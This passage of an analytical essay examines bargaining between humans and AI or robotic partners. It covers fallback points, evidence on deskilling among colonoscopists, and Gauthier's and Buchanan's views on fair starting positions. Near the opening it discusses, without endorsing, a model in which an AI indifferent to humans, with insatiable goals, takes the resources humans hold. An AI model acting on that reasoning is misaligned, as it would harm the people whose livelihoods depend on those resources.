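- Very unequal partners do stay together in nature, such as cells and their mitochondria. The stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.
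- Growth may make humans cheap to support, but an independent AI that does not care about them still loses output on every unit it leaves them.
- Laws can protect humans by making conflict costly for the AI. If they are to bind after humans have lost their leverage, the outcome depends on whoever enforces them.

Another objection is that an AI that does not need humans could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that δ would then be zero and humans would keep their baseline, but replies that an AI with insatiable goals would want the resources humans have. This objection seems to me the most important, because the whole gap between fallback and baseline comes from δ. The model shows what follows if δ is positive but does not estimate its size.

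### Lost skill as a lower fallback

Within a single task, losing practice or tools can also make the fallback worse than the situation before cooperation, even without any conflict. This is an inference from Mohseni's distinction, since the model does not include skills. The technician's fallback has fallen from 6 to 1, which corresponds to a δ of 5/6.

As with the driver who had lost practice, the agreement also gets worse for the technician. With skill and tools intact, it would be (8, 2), so losing them lowers the technician's agreed payoff by 2.5 an hour. If manual work is only an outside option, that payoff falls from 6 to 5.

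The evidence on whether people lose skill this quickly is mixed. It comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which AI can mark possible polyps on screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. Because the study was not randomised, a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

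Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each procedure. Six of the 13 got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

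The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish figure is more relevant to a dispute that interrupts regular use of the automation, and the Norwegian figure is more relevant to someone who stops using it permanently. A driver could then have a poor fallback in the first minutes of a dispute and a much better outside option over the following months.

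Neither study measured bargaining or payoffs. If a doctor's payoff were proportional to the detection rate, the Polish result would imply a δ of about 0.21, but nothing in the study supports that assumption. Patients would also bear much of the loss.

### Which starting point makes a bargain fair

A low fallback explains why the technician would accept 5.5, but it doesn't settle whether 5.5 is fair. Philosophers have debated a similar question about social contract theories, which justify moral or political rules by what people would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that such theories need a disagreement point, which it calls an initial position, to which people return if they make no agreement.

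Gauthier argues in *Morals by agreement* (1986) that the initial position must exclude any advantage that someone gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the proviso and derives it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who acquire property should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier therefore rejects threat points, which John Harsanyi had defended as the starting position. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints* that any unfairness at the start is likely to carry through to the result, however fair the bargaining procedure.

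Gauthier also rejects the view of the economist James Buchanan, who starts from the parties' actual power. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan imagines two people who live on separate islands and then find themselves on the same one. Each can now produce food, guard it or take the other's. They settle into an equilibrium in which neither gains by dividing their effort differently. He argues that they have a basis for a contract only once they reach this equilibrium. In the contract, both agree to put less effort into attack and defence.

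A constructed example shows how much the choice of disagreement point matters. Suppose A and B would get 3 and 8 if each kept what they produced, 5 and 3 in the equilibrium with theft, and a total of 13 if they cooperated fully.

| Starting point | Payoffs at d | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: the equilibrium with theft | (5, 3) | (7.5, 5.5) |
| Gauthier: each keeps what they produce | (3, 8) | (4, 9) |

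From Buchanan's starting point, B gains 2.5 by agreeing but ends up with 2.5 less than B would have had without theft. Buchanan accepts that if one side is strong enough, the contract may even amount to slavery, in which the weak work for slightly more than bare subsistence. John Rawls objected that without constraints on the initial position, the outcome could be "to each according to his threat advantage".

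Buchanan argues that A has no reason to accept 4 when fighting yields 5. He wants to explain how rights could emerge among self-interested people who do not start as equals. In a later chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he adds that the rights people will accept depend on the real or perceived differences between them.

Gauthier replies that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it relies on ideology, historical accident and differences in technology. B might honour the contract only as long as A can still steal. This gives A good reason to worry about the future, but it does not show that A loses by exploiting a lasting advantage. Buchanan's starting point therefore seems better for predicting an agreement, and Gauthier's for judging one.

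Critics also question whether a theory that derives morality from agreement can put a moral condition on the starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related dispute over whether rationality alone justifies treating the parties as symmetrically placed. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining. His revised principle selects the outcome that makes the smallest proportional gain from cooperation as large as possible. The principle still requires a minimum from which to measure the gain.

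The proviso is hard to apply when the partners share one vehicle. It allows people to worsen another's position to avoid worsening their own. At the junction, a driver who takes the left turn gets 10, the same as without the system, so gains nothing at the system's expense. A system that takes the right turn likewise gets 8, the same as without the driver. Both turns seem to satisfy the proviso, so it does not settle which one the partners should bargain from.

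Gauthier's condition gives clearer guidance in the workshop, where it matters how the fallback came about. If the technician chose to stop practising, nobody took anything from them. If the employer sold the hand tools to make the technician dependent on the robot, the employer gained a stronger position by worsening the technician's, even though d is (1, 0) in both cases. A designer who accepts Gauthier's condition could program the robot to bargain as if manual work were still worth 6 and offer the technician 8, although Buchanan's stronger party would have no reason to make that offer.
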